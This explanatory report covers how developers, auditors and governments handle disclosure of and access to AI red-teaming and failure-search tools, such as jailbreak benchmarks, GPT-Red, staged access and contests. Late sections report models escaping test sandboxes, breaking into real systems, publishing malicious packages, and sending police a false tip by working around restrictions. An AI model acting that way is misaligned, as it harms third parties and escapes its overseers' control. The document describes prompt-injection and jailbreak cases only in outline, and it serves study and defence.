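UN Regulation 155 covers cyberattacks on vehicles. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle in a country that applies the regulation, it must show that it has a system for managing cybersecurity, including monitoring for attacks and new vulnerabilities once the vehicles are on the road. It must report what it finds to the approval authority at least once a year, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the public. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024, but the US doesn't apply it.

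Some manufacturers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Tesla has one, and said in 2018 that good-faith research under its rules would not void a car's warranty. Such programmes mostly reward reports of ways to break into a car's computers.

Security and safety teams might both dismiss reports of the manoeuvres that ACERO finds. A security team might reject a report because a driver who cuts in lawfully to make a self-driving car crash hasn't broken into any computer system. A safety team might consider the manoeuvre too unusual to be a defect. A manufacturer that sent both security and safety reports to one team would be less likely to overlook these manoeuvres.

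### How MLCommons decides what to publish

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that produces AI benchmarks, had to decide how much detail to publish when it tested how well language models resist jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that the share of unsafe responses from eight open-weight models rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with jailbreaks. Publishing the jailbreaks would let others check this result but would also make them available for misuse.

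Maple and colleagues say that a decision to release should take account of:

- **Severity:** how bad the harm could be.
- **Transferability:** whether the weakness also exists in other systems.
- **Scalability:** whether an attacker could exploit it many times.
- **Patchability:** whether somebody can fix it.
- **Attacker effort:** whether the release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it.

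They treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. They published each model's overall result, and the average across all models for each type of harm and each category of attack. They withheld the exact prompts and the code from publication, but keep them available for authorised auditors and researchers to examine. Keeping the prompts secret also protects the test, because it stops developers from training their models on them.

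They didn't publish how each model performed on each type of harm, for reasons of accuracy as much as danger. The program that graded responses made more errors than they had aimed for, and each type of harm had only 24 original prompts. If a model gave unsafe responses to a fifth of 24 independent prompts, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Rewriting the same 24 prompts with several jailbreaks produces more responses, but doesn't make up for the small number of original prompts.

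Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. MLCommons expects to publish these results once it can give margins of error. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. Both harms are extreme, but the decisions differ because MLCommons also considered who could put the information to good use.

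### Applying the criteria to two findings

Suppose a failure search produces two findings. The first is that one company's cars don't brake for pale lorries under a low sun, and the company can fix this with an update in 60 days. The second is that a certain style of hidden text makes AI agents from eight companies forward private files, and some of those agents run on open-weight models.

| Criterion | Planner fault | Weakness shared by agents |
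|---|---|---|
| Severity | High: people could die | Moderate to high: theft of private files |
| Transferability | Low: one company's software | High: eight companies |
| Scalability | Low: depends on sun and traffic | High: one message can go to thousands of people |
| Patchability | Good | Partial, and poor for downloaded models |
| Effect of full details on an attacker's effort | Small | Large |

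The planner fault is the more severe finding but the safer one to publish. The company should tell the regulator and warn drivers at once. It could hold back the simulator settings until the update has reached the cars, although releasing them sooner seems to carry little risk.

The finder should tell all eight companies about the shared weakness at the same time, preferably through a coordinator. A complete fix may never come, because some of the downloaded models will never change. Instead of waiting for one, the finder could publish a general description after a fixed period, with advice on which features to switch off, and share the exact text of the attack only with auditors. This works only if readers can't rebuild the attack from the general description, which is hard to ensure when the missing part is text.

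The five criteria don't settle how to weigh one factor against another. Severity in particular can be a reason both to warn people and to withhold details. The criteria also leave out whether the people at risk could act on a warning, which matters a great deal in both examples.

### What outside auditors may publish

So far, whoever finds a failure has been free to publish it. Auditors who work inside a company usually give up some of that freedom in return for access. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues wrote that whoever runs a red-teaming exercise can choose whether to disclose details such as the scope of the tests and selected examples. OpenAI published such details in its own safety reports. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders publish their own conclusions.

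In October, Anthropic went first by giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping information private, which are that it could help malicious actors or that it is commercially sensitive.

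METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

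The lack of a veto therefore protected METR's conclusions much better than its evidence, so readers have to take more of the argument on trust. METR was able to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

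OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's rules include disclosure periods before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had said in September that developers should get time to fix problems before findings are published, and could request redactions.

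The terms differ between the assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

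Transluce has an unpaid six-week pilot to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

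The restriction on internal models is more serious than the redactions, because a model can harm outsiders even if they can't use it. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during testing. If Transluce found that an internal model was prone to behave that way, it could tell the committee but not Hugging Face or the public. The committee would then have to decide whether to warn anyone.

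Critics have focused on how much access assessors get. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo has since said that the limits may prevent it from determining whether the models could act against users.

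Anthropic's arrangement gives more access, but its first big test led to heavy redaction. OpenAI's assessors haven't published yet, so nobody can say which company's terms will lead to more public disclosure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. That right is worth having in any such agreement, because explaining those limits reveals none of the developer's secrets and shows readers how far they can trust a conclusion.

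### Telling the public before there is a fix

People have an interest in knowing that a system they use is unsafe, even if the maker can't fix it yet. Whether to tell them early depends on how much harm happens by accident, how many people would act on a warning, and how much the warning would help an attacker.

Suppose the planner fault causes one accidental crash every ten days, and the update takes 60 days. If the company stays silent, about six crashes will happen before the fault is fixed. If a warning leads half the drivers to stop using the system when the sun is low, it prevents about three of them. Silence would be better only if the warning enabled attackers to cause more than three crashes, which seems unlikely because the attack needs a particular angle of sunlight.

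The shared weakness causes no harm until an attacker finds it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that within 60 days, and that an attacker would then steal files from 500 people. If nobody is told, the expected number of victims is 50. Publishing the exact text on the first day could raise that number to nearly 500. A general warning might raise the chance of discovery to 20% but persuade half the users to switch off the feature, which would keep the expected number at 50 (20% of 250). If only a quarter of users switched it off, the expected number would be 75 (20% of 375).

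These figures are invented, but they show why a single deadline does not suit every failure. The public should be warned early about a failure that happens by accident. A failure that needs an attacker should stay private for a short time while the makers work on it and prepare a warning that people can act on.

Even if the repair is unfinished, the public should be told on a fixed date that the failure exists, how often it still happens and how to avoid it. The maker usually knows best how long a repair will take, but it also has the most to lose from bad publicity. With a learned system, it can always say truthfully that the repair is incomplete. A fixed date would keep up the pressure to fix the failure. The exact conditions or text that trigger it could stay private for longer if releasing them would mainly help attackers.

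## Who may use the tools, and what controls work?

A developer that doesn't want to publish a failure search in full can keep it private, let approved people use it, or publish only part of it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed early versions of these restrictions. It suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks before publishing, and that a central provider could license access to a capability, letting people use it without receiving the software.

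### Internal use only

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys. According to OpenAI's announcement, this keeps the malicious skills OpenAI deliberately trained into GPT-Red away from attackers, while its products still benefit from training against GPT-Red.

When its training ended, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, including GPT-5.5. Training GPT-5.6 against it did not protect people whose agents still ran on older models, and releasing GPT-Red at that point would have exposed all of them to attack.

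Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI considers GPT-Red too dangerous for anyone else to use. OpenAI's announcement is milder and doesn't discuss lending the tool to outside testers. The company has described how the training works, so another large AI developer could probably build something similar.

### Staged access for vetted defenders

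Under staged access, a developer gives a tool to vetted users first and widens access later, if at all. Anthropic chose this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in ordinary software rather than in driving planners but poses the same dual-use dilemma.

About 50 organisations had access in April 2026. In June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On request, it also offers trusted security teams the tools it built to help partners search faster.

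Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two reasons for this caution. Anthropic did not have safeguards good enough to prevent misuse of such a model after a public release, and it knew of no other developer that did. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders needed to use the time before then. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that the industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

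Defenders may have had less time than Anthropic expected. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Happe and colleagues describe the two models' capabilities as comparable. By 12 June, Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5, a model of this class, generally available, ten days after writing that it had not yet developed the necessary safeguards.

Fable and Mythos are now two versions of one model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public version, Fable, has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted organisations can use Mythos. Fable's safeguards have therefore become part of the access control. A universal jailbreak, a method that gets past those safeguards across a wide range of tasks, could give any Fable user much of what vetted users have.

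Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It tries to make such jailbreaks hard to develop, and monitors use so that it can shut down successful attacks. To support this monitoring, it keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default. This is awkward for auditors, because a robot maker that used the model to look for faults in an unreleased product would leave a record of them with Anthropic for a month. Anthropic is working on an alternative that monitors records stored on the customer's own systems.

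OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits many more people. In April 2026, OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Members prove their identity and then get models that refuse fewer security requests. Those in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive. OpenAI released this version first to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. Members still may not steal data, deploy malware or test systems without authorisation.

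OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues against choosing partners by hand. The company doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective criteria that software can increasingly apply.

Checking applicants' identities is fairer to small defenders than admitting only chosen organisations, but it doesn't establish what applicants intend to do. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 are attackers. If the check stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, it admits 9,405 defenders and 10 attackers, and excludes 495 honest applicants. A scheme limited to 200 chosen organisations might admit no attackers, but it would exclude nearly every defender.

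How much harm those 10 attackers could do depends on whether the company can stop them. In both schemes, the model stays on servers and users only send it requests, so the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. (OpenAI notes that it sees less when customers reach its models through another company's platform.) The company would have much less control if it gave users a copy of the model. Even a compiled program offers limited protection, because language models can now reverse-engineer closed-source software, according to Happe and colleagues.

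A carmaker could apply the same principle to an accurate driving simulator. Auditors could submit scenarios and receive the results without downloading the simulator, and the carmaker could look for users who seemed to be practising an attack.

### Sharing part of a tool

Academic researchers rarely have the staff to run a service like that, so some publish only part of their work. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe an automated search for text that gets past a language model's safety training. They publish the code and the search's library of strategies but withhold the attacks it found.

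Withholding the list of failures keeps it from people who wouldn't bother to run the tool. It does little to stop anyone else, because the tool is built to produce such a list and runs on a single consumer graphics card with a free language model. Withholding the list protects more when the search needs a lot of computing power or a private simulator. MLCommons, by contrast, withheld both its jailbreak prompts and its code.

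*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes tighter limits. Under its ethics statement, attack data would go to verified safety researchers, and anyone requesting the trained attacker's weights would first have to pass a check of their institutional affiliation.

Checking an applicant's affiliation takes little effort, and it gives the researchers somebody to hold responsible if a copy leaks. But affiliation is a poor test of skill or honesty. A university may employ careless people, and some good testers don't belong to a relevant institution. For example, the most successful participant in Gray Swan's first public red-teaming contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. The researchers also can't take the weights back once they have sent them out.

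### Supervised contests

Gray Swan's contests let outsiders like that lawyer test AI models without giving them a tool they can keep. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company opened a redesigned platform in October 2026. Gray Swan's biggest competition so far offered $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through prompt injection, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it.

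Participants attack agents in simulated environments, so a successful attack does no real damage. Gray Swan and outside testers first check whether an agent could escape these environments, and Gray Swan monitors the agents during the contest. A human must direct each agent. The company bars anyone it catches ignoring a misbehaving agent.

Gray Swan's public contests use only models with their usual safeguards. It sometimes offers models without safeguards in private contests, where it vets the participants and has them sign nondisclosure agreements. This restricts access to the more dangerous tests while keeping the others open to the public.

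Contests have limits as audits. The organisers choose the targets and the goals, and a company that doesn't take part learns little about its own product. Finding enough skilled testers is also a problem. The contest community grew to about 15,000 people, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do the work, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company has added training challenges for beginners.

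### Open tools

Anyone can download garak, an Nvidia scanner that tries a library of mostly known attacks on a language model, and PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit for building automated red-teaming tests. Anthropic's Petri is also open source, but Anthropic restricts another testing tool, which suggests that it judges tools by what they can do instead of following a single rule.

Happe and colleagues describe an argument over open release in computer security that goes back to the 1990s. Practitioners believed that publishing flaws and tools was essential to make defenders act, while software makers preferred private reports. Metasploit came out of the practitioners' tradition of open release.

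The developer of an open tool can build in restrictions, such as asking a human to approve each risky step. Happe and colleagues point out that this protects honest users from accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, who can approve an attack on somebody else's system. An attacker who has the source code can also remove the restriction.

### How the options compare

| Option | Who can use it to audit | What an outsider needs to build an equivalent | Can the developer reverse the choice? |
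|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use (GPT-Red) | The developer | The computing budget of a large AI company | Yes, by widening access later |
| Hosted access for vetted users (Mythos, GPT-5.4-Cyber) | Approved people and organisations | A model of similar ability with weak safeguards | Yes, by closing accounts, although users keep what they found |
| Weights shared after an affiliation check (*Adaptive Instruction Composition*) | Researchers at accepted institutions | The skill to train another attacker, or a leaked copy | No, once copies are out |
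| Public code, private attacks (REPRO) | Anyone | One graphics card, to recreate the attacks | Only for the attacks |
| Supervised contest (Gray Swan) | Anyone who enters, on the models offered | A similar agent to practise on | Partly, because participants remember their methods |
| Fully open (garak, PyRIT) | Anyone | Nothing | No |

A developer can release a restricted tool at any time, but it can't reliably withdraw one after release. Copies of ARTEX, for example, survived after its developer withdrew it. This favours starting with restricted access when nobody knows how dangerous a tool is. However, restricting access also prevents outsiders from using the tool to find failures, and a developer that never reviews its decision may keep a tool restricted long after attackers have built their own.

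### Who tests the developers?

The main objection to closed tools is that the developer judges its own product. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can check how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists GPT-Red. AI agents from smaller makers may also go untested against any attacker of that strength, even though criminals can attack them just as easily.

Developers can reply that they give outside auditors access. OpenAI gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

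These examples answer only part of the objection, because the auditors received the product but not necessarily the developer's best search tool. An auditor with a weaker tool might find no failures in an agent that GPT-Red would break. A fuller answer would be for the developer to run its private search on targets and goals that the auditor chooses, and to give the auditor the complete results.

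Auditors also need to run their own searches. Gray Swan's attacks showed a much smaller improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI's did, and OpenAI's test alone would not have revealed this difference.

A closed tool can also help smaller makers. In OpenAI's office, GPT-Red attacked a vending-machine agent from another company, Andon Labs, and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses it found. OpenAI could offer this as a service, in which a company submits its agent and receives a list of failures without getting access to GPT-Red. But competitors might not want to send OpenAI an unreleased agent. A government institute or a nonprofit might be a better host, if it could protect both the tool and the growing list of weaknesses in companies' agents.

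### When a tester acts on real systems

Restricting who may use a tool doesn't limit what the tool does. A failure search in a driving simulator can't hurt anyone while it runs. But a test of an AI agent may give the agent a browser, a command line or login details, because an agent without realistic tools won't show realistic failures. If those tools reach beyond the test, the agent can damage other people's systems.

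In 2026, AI models being tested broke into real systems several times. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

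In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

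Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 3,000 of the transcripts at random would have had an 88% chance of finding none of the six. Spot checks therefore can't show that a test is contained, for the same reason that a few thousand random drives can't show that a car is safe.

Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. One model, Opus 4.7, had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, but the newest model had stopped. By September, Anthropic was calling the models' actions misaligned, although still narrowly confined to the exercises. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

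A wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner, Irregular (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Vetting for staged access usually checks for bad intentions, but Irregular is a specialist that was working with Anthropic's permission, so a check of its motives would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who lends out a powerful tester should also inspect the environment where the borrower will run it.

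On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, this time on live websites during tests and internal use. The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms.

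Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes other cases from the same report. Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server when it couldn't reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each of these agencies. It described the real-world impact as minimal.

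The false tip did little harm, since the police site marked it as spam and never passed it to investigators. The slow detection is more worrying. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until the company told them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for agents that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it, or unexpectedly get internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also moved some public tests offline and stopped others, and it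 is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

These measures are better than written instructions because a network block works even if the agent misunderstands its situation or ignores what it has read. Anthropic also reports that new tooling blocked every case described in the October report. That is a useful minimum, but the test covered only known failures, so a new kind of workaround might still get through.

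Cutting off the internet also makes the tests less realistic. An agent that behaves well on saved copies of web pages may behave differently on live ones, so Anthropic could miss failures that its customers later encounter. One compromise would be to run most tests offline and allow live access only to websites whose owners have agreed to take part. For robots and cars, the equivalent is a closed track or a cage, with an emergency stop that the system under test can't override.

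Here too, the developer judges its own containment. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, one of the groups that assess OpenAI, said it was encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but argued that the incidents show the need for credible third-party verification. In July, Anthropic was discussing such a review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

### Export controls and review before publication

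Governments have tried to restrict these tools by law, with mixed results. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among about forty countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control list. They wanted to limit the spread of software for breaking into computers.

Security researchers objected that the controls would obstruct their ordinary work, which often crosses borders. A researcher may need to send a working demonstration of a flaw to a software maker in another country, or report the flaw to a foreign bug-bounty programme. Someone who found a piece of text that could hijack AI agents from eight companies might have needed export licences before warning some of those companies.

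Happe and colleagues recount that researchers, bug-bounty platforms and major software companies protested against the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls between 2015 and 2017. The US declined to implement the controls as originally written, and the arrangement's members narrowed them to allow benign security work. The rules also exempt software that is already freely available to the public, so they can restrict a company that sells an attack tool abroad but don't cover a free one on GitHub.

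In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two AI models, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who live in the US or work for Anthropic. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export control powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

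The government's letter gave no details of its concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic said the method worked only in narrow circumstances and revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders can't judge whether that account is fair because the government hasn't published its evidence. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

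The episode shows that a government can shut down a hosted model within hours and restore it later, which it can't do with software that people have downloaded. But the method is blunt, since the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to take a product off the market, developers have a reason to discourage people from looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading AI companies, although it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

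The US government has also used less drastic means, such as asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Staged access may therefore become something governments request as well as something companies choose.

A review before publication, as Brundage and colleagues proposed, could deal with individual tools more precisely. Happe and colleagues suggest adapting the rules for dangerous biological research. Before developers published a new security model, a review board would consider how it might spread. If a model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, researchers would test it only in isolation and wouldn't publish it openly.

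Such review boards could work at universities and companies, which already have people who could sit on them. They would not have stopped the publication of ARTEX, because an individual developer released it with no institution to review it.
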